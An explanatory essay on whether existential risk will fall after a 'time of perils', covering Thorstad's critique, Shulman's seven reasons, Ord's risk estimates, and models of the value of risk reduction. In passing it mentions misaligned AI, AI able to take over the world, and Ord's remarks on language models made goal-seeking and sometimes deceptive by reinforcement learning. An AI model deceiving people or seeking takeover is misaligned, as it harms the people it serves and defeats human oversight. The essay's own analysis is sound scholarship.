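# Is existential risk about to fall sharply? The critiques and the replies

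## What the claim of a coming fall in existential risk says

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse, is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Philosophers debate it mainly because it bears on longtermism, the view that the best things we can do now are best mainly because of their effects on the far future. Many longtermists conclude that reducing existential risk matters far more than almost anything else, since so many lives could follow ours. But if every century is as dangerous as many longtermists take this one to be, humanity probably won't survive long enough for most of those lives to exist.

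The philosopher David Thorstad has argued since 2022 that the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall are too weak. Others, including the researcher Carl Shulman, think a much safer world is likely if humanity gets through the present danger.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition has it, is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) introduces the idea with two cases from Derek Parfit. In the first, a war kills 99% of the world's people, and recovery is possible but takes centuries. In the second, the war kills everyone. Only the second is certain to be an existential catastrophe.

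Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. It includes the chance that a nuclear war ends humanity, but not the larger chance of a nuclear war that humanity recovers from. Per-century risk, r, is the chance of an existential catastrophe during a century, given that humanity survives to the start of that century. If r stays at 20%, humanity has about a one in three chance of lasting five more centuries and about a one in nine chance of lasting ten.

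A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts. Asteroid impact is an example, because people face it in every century in which they live on only one planet and cannot deflect incoming asteroids. A transition risk is one that humanity faces once, while passing from one condition to another, such as the risk in first building AI systems more capable than people. The difference matters here because only a transition risk goes away by itself, once the transition is over.

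Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The world would be much closer to it if we reliably caught every dangerous pathogen early and the major powers maintained an effective ban on the worst weapons century after century.

### Sagan, Ord and Thorstad

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines a history that may have occurred on many planets. Life slowly emerges, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent creatures discover that science can both save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

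Sagan makes no forecast for Earth in the passage, and gives no odds or date for getting through. The civilisations that survive do so by luck or restraint. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that humanity will destroy itself if it keeps gaining power without gaining wisdom, and says that any civilisation that lasts will have to settle space.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this picture to the present, which he calls "the precipice". He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that humanity has at least 200,000 years behind it and perhaps a billion years of habitable Earth ahead, and that its growing power has put that future at risk. The period would end with existential security, which Ord calls a "hypothetical future state" in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He likens most current work on existential risk to putting out fires. Security would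 also take norms, treaties and institutions that stop new fires from spreading, and he expects that work to take decades. Ord is describing a goal, which one can share while doubting that humanity will reach it.

Thorstad states the hypothesis in a testable form. Existential risk stays high for a perilous period of N centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a much lower level, r_l. If the risk during the perilous period, r, is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a period of two centuries and a 33% chance of surviving one of five.

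People also use the phrase more loosely. *Time of perils*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the hypothesis as the view that we now live in a period of unusually high risk. Someone could accept that view because of nuclear weapons alone and have no opinion about the level of risk in the year 2500. The ethical argument needs the stronger claim that risk will fall fairly soon and that the fall will be large and lasting.

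### How high the risk is now

Thorstad calls the view that existential risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and he sets the risk at 20% in his examples. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a similar figure, a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisational collapse by then at 50%, although a collapse need not be permanent and so need not be an existential catastrophe. Most of the debate refers to Ord's estimates.

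| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years (2020) | Ord's view of the change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | none given |
| Total | 1 in 6 | no new total |

Toby Ord's estimates are one person's considered guesses. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Others think even the order of magnitude is wrong, and *Critical review of The Precipice* largely challenges the figures for AI and engineered pandemics.

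Almost none of the estimated risk comes from natural causes, since the total is more than 1,600 times the natural risk. AI and engineered pandemics together make up about four fifths of the total, if one simply adds the figures. A proposed cause of the fall therefore has to reduce those two dangers, or most of the risk will remain.

Ord has revisited his numbers but not replaced them. In the 2024 talk he said that none of them had "moved that far", given how coarsely he had rounded them. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading well below the worst pathway and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse, and funding for work on arms reduction was collapsing. On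 AI, he said the race between the largest technology companies raised the risk, while better governance and the move to language models, which at the time were not inherently agents pursuing their own goals, lowered it.

That last source of comfort has weakened. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord discussed language models that reinforcement learning had made goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. This is an estimate of when the danger would arrive, not of how large it is, so one in six remains the figure to debate.

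### Why risk might fall

Shulman gave the most compact case for a fall in September 2022, in a comment on the EA Forum. He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post whose argument was that a fall to zero is "not realistic". Shulman thought it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. The EA Forum entry reproduces his seven reasons, which come to this:

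1. Wealth and technology protect people completely against natural disasters.
2. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation, installed everywhere, stop biological threats.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war have the technology to live through the nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so an economy can regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space survive a disaster that strikes one place.
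6. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on the goals people intend for it, holds off misaligned AI and much else.
7. Technology lets policies last, as when AI police enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world moves from one arrangement to another until it lands in a stable one.

Shulman thinks humanity will more likely than not reach a robust state of this kind. He estimates that the remaining risk would then be roughly one in a million per century, excluding possibilities such as our living in a simulation that someone switches off.

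The seven reasons differ greatly in importance. By Ord's numbers, complete protection against natural disasters would remove only one part in 1,600 of the total risk. A sharp fall would have to come from biological defences, aligned AI and lasting policies. The point about lasting policies is the only one that explains why risk, once low, would stay low. But a stable arrangement can also be a bad one, and a bad arrangement that nobody could ever undo would itself be an existential catastrophe.

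Others have defended two ideas that are not on Shulman's list. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that societies will choose to spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose.

### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad's argument first appeared in March 2022 in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The paper extends a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski of the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad posted a version on the EA Forum that August, and the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the paper in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*.

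Both versions have to explain why more technology would not raise the risk further. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given humanity unprecedented means of destruction. Future technology will probably be far more advanced than ours.

Pessimists need to answer this question because they themselves hold that human activity has raised the risk. The gap between Ord's figure for natural causes and his total shows how much danger he thinks human activity has added. But the question alone does not show that risk will rise, and Thorstad says only that the pessimist's reasoning "might be taken to suggest" it. Technology also protects people. Ord points out that before Covid the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine was ten years, and that several different Covid vaccines were ready within one. Whether risk rises or falls depends on whether protection improves faster than the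 means of destruction, which can't be determined from a general trend in technology.

Getting past AI would help a great deal, but by Ord's figures it would not bring existential security unless AI then removed most of the other dangers. Suppose the main danger, building advanced AI, is a transition risk that humanity faces only once, this century, and survives. Subtracting AI from Ord's total leaves about one in fifteen. Subtracting engineered pandemics as well leaves about one in thirty, which is still more than three times the highest post-peril risk that Thorstad tries in his examples, 1% per century. Engineered pandemics also don't look like a transition risk. As Ord says, very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but the chance that somebody will grows with the number of people who could, and surviving one century does not shrink that number.

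Thorstad examines three proposed causes of a fall (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds the arguments for them inconclusive. In a footnote in both versions, he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. That is fair, but the omission is large because much of Shulman's case depends on the hope that aligned AI will keep the peace.

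### Three claims to keep apart

Thorstad calls the hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract of the working paper, "not well supported" in the published article, and "unlikely to be true" in a blog post also titled *High Risk, Low Reward*. These verdicts differ, and treating them as the same makes the debate confusing.

The claim that risk will not fall is a forecast, and defending it requires positive grounds for expecting danger to last. One such ground would be that each new generation of technology will bring new ways to destroy civilisation faster than anyone can guard against them. *The discount rate is not zero* makes a claim of this kind, though its author grants that humanity may well become resilient to natural risks.

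The claim that we have no good reason to expect a fall is about the arguments made so far. Thorstad spends most of his effort defending it by finding faults in those arguments. Even if the claim is correct, risk could still fall for a reason nobody has yet described well. Concluding that a fall is probably not coming requires a further premise about what to believe when the arguments for a fall fail. The two sides disagree about that premise, and about whether even a small chance of a fall would be enough for the longtermist.

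Thorstad uses a model to argue that if existential risk is high now, the best ways of reducing it have astronomically high expected value only if the risk later falls. He calls the view that they have such value the astronomical value thesis. Shulman could accept this conditional claim without giving up anything, because someone who expects a fall can take it as a reason to work on existential risk now. The claim doesn't apply if risk is already very low, because the future is then long in expectation without a fall. Thorstad also allows that some ways of reducing risk may be well worth paying for because they benefit people alive today. In his blog post, he draws the odd conclusion that people who try to win support for this work by arguing that the risk is high are supporting their opponents' argument, unless they can also give grounds for expecting the risk to drop.

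## How far and how soon risk must fall to matter

Thorstad's claim that longtermists need risk to fall comes from a short calculation. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) presented a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what assumptions would make it vast. Adamczewski (2017) developed a similar model in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad combined the model with high estimates of risk and tried four ways of changing it to make the value of reducing risk astronomical. The only one he found promising was a fall in risk.

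### The Simple Model

The model assumes that every century humanity lives through has the same value, v, that the risk per century, r, never changes, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The third assumption in effect limits the model to extinction. Thorstad later relaxes the first two assumptions but keeps the third because he doubts that dropping it would make reducing risk more important.

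Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives the century, which has probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the next century only if it survives both, which has probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, V[W], is the sum of these terms:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

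Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing to later risk. A 10% cut takes the risk from 20% to 18%, so the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. That is an increase of one fortieth. Every term in the sum contains the chance of surviving this century, so the value of the future also rises by one fortieth, from 4v to 4.1v. The project is worth 0.1v. In general, if X is the project:

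V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

Here fr is the extra chance of getting through this century, and v/r is the value of getting through, which is this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it. The two r's cancel, so halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it proportionally shortens the future that the project might save.

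This also means that no project of this kind can be worth more than v, even if it removes all of this century's risk. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. If a project made this century perfectly safe, the risk in the next century would still be 20%, and people at its start would again expect four more centuries. The project would therefore have added only one century to humanity's expected future.

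That can still be a lot. A project that removed one ten-thousandth of this century's risk would be worth a hundredth of a year of life for everyone in the world, or 80 million years of life across eight billion people. But the gain no longer dwarfs everything else one could do. Thorstad gives the example of a project that removes a trillionth of the risk, which may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

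In the model, existential risk works like a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, far below the several per cent that economists often use, but over 10,000 years it reduces the value of a benefit by a factor of about five billion. Some critics of longtermism discount future benefits merely because they come later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. Thorstad points out that anyone who thinks existential risk is high and lasting can discount the far future heavily because of the risk alone.

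Extinction risk may also affect how much people invest in the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled people who care to varying degrees about their descendants. In the model, people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they can't offset the risk of human extinction this way. Extinction risk therefore makes them more impatient, and a greater risk gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. Growiec and Prettner use this to explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes, so they are unlikely to see it as a reason to spend less.

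### Changes that leave risk high

One might object that halving a 20% risk is much harder than halving a 2% risk, so the fair comparison is taking one percentage point off each. That comparison is even worse for the pessimist, because on the Simple Model a percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while one off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. The most anyone can gain is still v, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

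A better objection is that future centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and may live longer and happier lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. With linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the present one. With quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation that settles space at a steady speed in every direction, since the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time. These are the values of a 10% cut in this century's risk:

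| Value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes cutting risk more valuable in every case, but least for pessimists. With cubic growth, the same cut in risk is worth over a million times more to someone who puts the risk at 0.2% per century than to someone who puts it at 20%. At 20%, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries, so it will probably miss the most valuable ones. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. Demographers project that the human population will shrink, and a civilisation would have to start soon and be very intent on expansion to keep spreading in all directions for many centuries.

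If the value of a century grew exponentially, by contrast, by 25% every century for ever (about 0.22% a year), the growth would offset a 20% risk per century and the expected value of the future would be infinite. *High risk, low reward* dismisses such growth as implausible. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year from today's level, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. This is a good reason to reject exponential growth that never stops, but it doesn't rule out a huge burst of growth that levels off.

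A project might also reduce risk in later centuries. Thorstad grants that new institutions could do this for a few hundred years, but it would not help much. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries would gain humanity just ten centuries. Even a project that cut risk by the same fraction in every century, for ever, could have a modest value:

V[X] = f/(1 − f) × v/r

If risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. Thorstad doubts that anything we set up today will still be lowering risk millions of years from now. The more telling point is that even the 90% cut, which would bring risk down to 2% per century, would give humanity only 49 more centuries on average. A permanent cut from 20% to 0.01% would be worth almost 10,000v, so a lasting reduction can have enormous value, but it has to be much deeper than 90%.

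### A fall after N centuries

In the time of perils model, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to r_l. Let V_SAFE be the expected value of the future for people who have survived the perilous period. The Simple Model's formula gives V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. This is 99v if r_l is 1% per century, 999v if it is 0.1% and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f again adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. If humanity does survive, it has the value of this century and some chance of living through the rest of the perilous period, which together are worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. It also has a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of getting through the remaining N − 1 perilous centuries and reaching V_SAFE. Multiplying all this by fr gives:

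V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

The term before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period. It can never exceed v, so any very large gain has to come from the term with V_SAFE. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% (from 20% to 18%) adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Survivors then have an 80% chance of surviving the next century and reaching a future worth 999v. The gain from the V_SAFE term is therefore 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v.

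Thorstad worked out the value of a 10% cut for perilous periods of different lengths, with the risk during the period set at 20% per century:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The prose of the working paper and of the journal article's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk. The formula and Thorstad's own table give 16.)

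When the perilous period is short, a post-peril risk ten times lower makes the cut about ten times as valuable. But each additional century of peril reduces the gain from the time after the period by a fifth, so that gain halves about every three centuries. By N = 50, the post-peril risk hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the perilous period.

*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with two people. The first has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and will probably live a long and happy life if she survives. She should devote a great deal to surviving, since she has a 64% chance even without help. The second faces the same daily risk for a year. Her chance of surviving is less than one in a trillion trillion, and making one day safer would barely change it, so she does better to make her remaining days as happy as possible.

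If the perilous period is short, a higher risk can make the project more valuable, as most people would expect. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 160v when the present risk is 20% but only about 20v when it is 2%. The gain beyond the perilous period is greatest when the present risk equals one divided by the number of perilous centuries, which is 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten. So pessimism about the present weakens the case for reducing risk only if the danger will last too long.

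Thorstad doesn't set a threshold for "astronomical" value, and readers may disagree about whether 160 centuries qualifies. Longtermists often have much longer futures in mind. Ord's billion years of habitable Earth is ten million centuries, and humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century to last that long on average. If risk fell to Shulman's estimate of one in a million per century after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut now would be worth about 16,000v.

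### Dangers that remain or return

The post-peril risk in these calculations is the total from all sources, so one surviving danger can keep the value of cutting risk now low. Suppose that after two perilous centuries every danger vanished except engineered pandemics, which stayed at Ord's estimate of one in thirty per century. V_SAFE would be only 29v, and a 10% cut in risk now would be worth half a century.

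If only natural dangers remained, and their risk were Ord's one in 10,000, the cut would be worth 160v. Protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes would therefore matter a great deal to a civilisation that had dealt with everything else, which could not reach Shulman's one in a million without it.

Danger may also return after it falls, if new weapons appear or the institutions that kept old ones in check fail. Suppose that one later century in a hundred carries a 20% risk and the other ninety-nine are safe. The average post-peril risk is then 0.2% per century, V_SAFE is about 500v, and a 10% cut in today's risk is worth about 8v if the present perilous period lasts two centuries. For the average to be as low as 0.01%, only one later century in 2,000 could be this dangerous, and for it to be as low as Shulman's one in a million, only one in 200,000 could be.

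A long calm period is therefore weak evidence for the kind of fall in risk that longtermists need. In this example, people living through ninety-nine safe centuries would naturally think the time of perils was over, and they would be wrong. The longtermist case depends on whether the cause of that safety would also deal with dangers nobody has met yet.

### Other paths of risk and value

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, built a more flexible version of the model. It works in years instead of centuries, and each year t has its own risk, r_t, and its own value, v_t:

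E(w) = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

A project cuts risk by a fraction f for a chosen number of years, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. Thorstad's projects protect people for a century or for ever, but a real project's protection may be much shorter. For example, Muñoz Morán considers a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which a new government might repeal after five years.

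The report combines four paths of risk with five paths of value. The risk can be constant, peak in a single perilous period, peak in two perilous periods with a calm one between them, or decline gradually towards a floor. The report adds logistic growth to the paths of value, in which value rises steeply and then levels off. The table gives the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

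| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The project is worth about four hours if risk and value are both constant, and about three days if risk falls after one perilous period. If risk falls and value also grows cubically, the project is worth 54,600 years. A fall in risk and growth in value each increase the effect of the other, because a longer future includes the centuries in which growth has made life most valuable.

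A 10% cut can be very valuable even when post-peril risk is as high as 1% per century, if value grows quadratically or cubically. Thorstad writes that at that level of risk, it becomes very hard to see how any further change to the model could make the cut very valuable. But Muñoz Morán assumes about that much risk, 0.01% a year, and still gets large values with quadratic and cubic growth. In Thorstad's own model, with two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 1%, the cut is worth 1.6v if value is constant, about 32,000v with quadratic growth and nearly ten million v with cubic growth. So if value grows that fast, risk can fall much less and the cut can still be very valuable. But the growth has to last a very long time, since in the cubic case the centuries that contribute most are about 300 centuries away, and each would be worth about 27 million times as much as ours.

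The logistic results are large even when risk never falls. In the constant-risk row, the danger stays at about 20% per century, and the project is still worth 180 years. Scaled up to a 10% cut lasting a century, that would be roughly 36,000 centuries. Pessimism can therefore be combined with astronomical value without a fall in risk, if value rises enormously within the few centuries that humanity can expect to have. To get 180 years from so small a cut, an average year of the remaining future would have to be worth some 360,000 of ours. Muñoz Morán mentions AI as a possible cause of such a rise, but anyone relying on this needs an argument for it, just as someone relying on a fall in risk does.

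A second perilous period reduces the project's value by only about a fifth. This is consistent with the earlier case in which perils recurred forever, because the project can keep most of its value through one or two more bad centuries, but not through an endless series of them. If value is constant, a gradual decline in risk adds almost nothing to the project's worth. At the rate Muñoz Morán chose, risk falls so slowly that the project is worth only about 5% more than if risk never fell.

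The persistence of a project's effect matters most during a perilous period. With one perilous century and constant value, a project whose effect lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one whose effect lasts five. Extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the project's value, because little risk is left to remove after the perilous century. An effect that lasted 2,000 years would be worth more with two perilous periods than with one, since it could reduce risk in both.

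Muñoz Morán guesses that few projects will reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same work a few years later. This guess could be wrong for the projects longtermists care about most, such as building aligned AI, which might lower risk permanently. But a single project may contribute very little to that outcome.

Some readers thought that the report's post-peril risk was far too high. A comment on the forum version, titled *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that an annual risk of one in 10,000 gives humanity a chance of about 10^−43 of surviving another million years. It also implies that a civilisation that had already survived two million years would be no more likely to survive the next million. That seems wrong, partly because such a long record would be evidence that the risk was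 lower than anyone had thought. Muñoz Morán replied that the default settings are based on little data and may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The comment is right that the result depends heavily on this floor. Muñoz Morán's proof that the expected value of the future is finite in the scenarios considered requires that risk never fall all the way to zero. The figures in the table show how strongly the result depends on the assumptions, but not which assumptions are true.

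### What has to be true for AI to bring the fall

David Bernard took a different approach in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. The report lists 18 premises that the AI version of the argument may need. In this version, misaligned AI is the main danger now, and aligned AI lowers risk and keeps it low. Bernard doesn't calculate the value of reducing risk or assign a probability to each premise.

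Only five of the premises are about the fall itself. Aligned AI would have to be able to solve the other existential risks, and it would have to protect people from any misaligned AI built later. It would have to remain aligned indefinitely and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. And humanity would have to survive any unknown danger until someone could deal with it. The other premises are that risk is high now, that the future would be large and good, and that we morally ought to add up the value of future lives without discounting them much.

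Bernard thinks it reasonable to give this version of the argument a low probability, because so many uncertain premises may all have to be true. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously. Some premises may be unnecessary, and they are not independent, since an AI able to control engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI.

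The figures are also a poor guide to how likely the fall is, since most of the premises are about other things. Five premises concern the fall. If each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 24%, and at 90% each it would be 59%. The list is more useful for checking proposed causes of the fall. An AI that solved every present danger but drifted from its goals after a thousand years would not bring existential security, and neither would one that stayed aligned but could not prevent great-power war. The longtermist may need only a small chance that all the premises are true, but that is a separate question.

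### What a cause of the fall must do

Unless an enormous rise in value comes first, a cause of the fall has to meet four conditions if it is to reconcile high risk now with astronomical value:

1. The fall comes early, within a few centuries at most if risk is around 20% per century. Ten centuries of delay cancel out the benefit of a post-peril risk ten times lower.
2. Risk falls by several orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 0.01% per century means dividing it by 2,000, and reaching Shulman's estimate means dividing it by 200,000. Long and rapid growth in value would make a smaller fall enough.
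3. The fall covers every major risk, including those that new technology will create. Several causes could share the work, as they do on Shulman's list, but together they must leave no large danger untouched.
4. Risk stays low for as long as the future that longtermists hope for. A safeguard that works for a thousand years adds only ten centuries unless something else takes over when it fails.

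## Whether technological maturity would end the danger

Pessimists think existential risk is high mainly because of new inventions, and the number of possible inventions may be limited. If so, new dangers will eventually stop arriving and defences will have time to catch up with the old ones. This would happen at or near technological maturity, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines as a level of productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

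The argument has four steps:

1. Only a finite number of dangerous technologies are possible, so people eventually stop discovering new ones.
2. Humanity survives until then.
3. An adequate defence is possible against every danger that people have discovered by then.
4. People build those defences and keep them working.

The argument works best for natural disasters, which come first on Shulman's list in the EA Forum entry. An asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption could put enough dust into the air to ruin harvests around the world, and soot from a nuclear war could do the same. People with sealed shelters, plenty of power and food grown under artificial light could survive any of the three. Asteroids and volcanoes also don't adapt to defences, so a defence that works once should keep working. But natural disasters are a tiny part of the risk in Ord's estimates, and the other dangers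 are harder to defend against.

Bostrom thinks that a mature civilisation would probably be safe. He uses the term "subsequent ruination" for cases in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently. He says the probability of this might be low, and perhaps extremely low if humanity gets the initial setup right. His reasons are that fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover and that humanity would have space colonies and superintelligent advisers.

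This estimate depends partly on definitions. If humanity reached maturity split into hostile factions and then slid into ruin, Bostrom would count the loss as an "ephemeral realisation" of humanity's potential rather than as subsequent ruination. So a civilisation can be technologically mature and still be doomed. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air that won't be safe until it reaches space, even if it saves fuel. The comparison assumes that there is a safe place to reach, which steps 3 and 4 have to establish.

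### How many dangerous discoveries come first

Technological maturity partly answers Thorstad's objection that more advanced technology might bring more risk, because the trend has to stop when nothing is left to discover. But humanity might have to get through many dangerous discoveries before then.

Suppose that each remaining dangerous discovery has the same, independent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them is then:

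| Chance of catastrophe per discovery | 10 discoveries | 50 discoveries | 100 discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Nobody has a good estimate of either number. But the table does show that a finite list is not reassuring by itself, since it can easily be long enough that we would not survive it.

To support the time of perils hypothesis, maturity also has to come within a few centuries if risk stays around 20% per century until then. Bostrom doesn't give a date, and he calls a delay of even several million years "brief" when the question is how much value humanity will eventually realise.

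Technological maturity could come within decades if AI takes over most research. Humanity would then face state risks, such as nuclear war, for less time before reaching maturity. But the number of dangerous discoveries would not fall, and people would have less time to prepare for each one. If a hundred discoveries with a 1% risk each arrived over fifty years instead of a thousand, humanity would still have at best a 37% chance of surviving them all.

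But risk could fall long before technological maturity. The worst discoveries might come early, or a few general defences might protect people from many dangers at once. Shulman's case for biological safety relies on general defences, and it requires only ones that people can already describe.

### What stays dangerous after the last discovery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

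Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have worked it out, and could not have removed the materials from everyday life. Almost everyone would refuse to destroy a city, but a few people would do it out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

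One such discovery is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many good ones come before it. It would stay dangerous even after every discovery had been made because, as Bostrom writes, "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Technological maturity would end the transition risk of making new discoveries, but the state risk of living with the old ones would continue.

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology. It closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough, or when civilisation loses the ability to use the technology. If no protection is possible and civilisation keeps its technology, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks the world may be permanently vulnerable to nuclear weapons, and he allows that destruction may have the advantage "even at technological maturity".

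Small risks add up when many people have the means of destruction. Suppose a million groups could each cause an existential catastrophe, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is 63%. To bring the total down to Shulman's one in a million per century, each group's chance would have to be about one in a hundred trillion per year. Deterrence and background checks are very unlikely to achieve that. A mature civilisation would need defences that make such attacks fail, or nearly perfect control over who can attempt them.

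Bostrom's hypothesis is weaker than the image of the black ball suggests. He proposes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing or global governance. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Most events of that size would not be existential catastrophes. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, technology could still make the world safe, but only in combination with good institutions.

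### Asteroid deflection

Some protective technologies are themselves dangerous. Bostrom gives meteor deflection as an example of a technology that could end a natural vulnerability. Thorstad uses almost the same technology in *High risk, low reward* to show that safety research can increase risk.

Thorstad cites growing evidence that an asteroid impact in the Cretaceous period killed every land mammal heavier than five kilograms. A similar impact could well kill us. People can already prepare by stockpiling food, but full safety would require the ability to deflect large asteroids. Yet Ord and other leading pessimists think developing that ability would be a bad idea. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and Thorstad says this would make it more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

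Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so in a typical century, a country able to deflect asteroids would have no large one to push away but might have several it could turn into weapons.

Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 per century, so the risk from asteroids can't be higher than that. Asteroid deflection therefore lowers existential risk only if the chance of its catastrophic misuse is lower than the risk from asteroids. To bring existential risk down to Shulman's one in a million per century, a civilisation would have to keep the chance of misuse below that figure.

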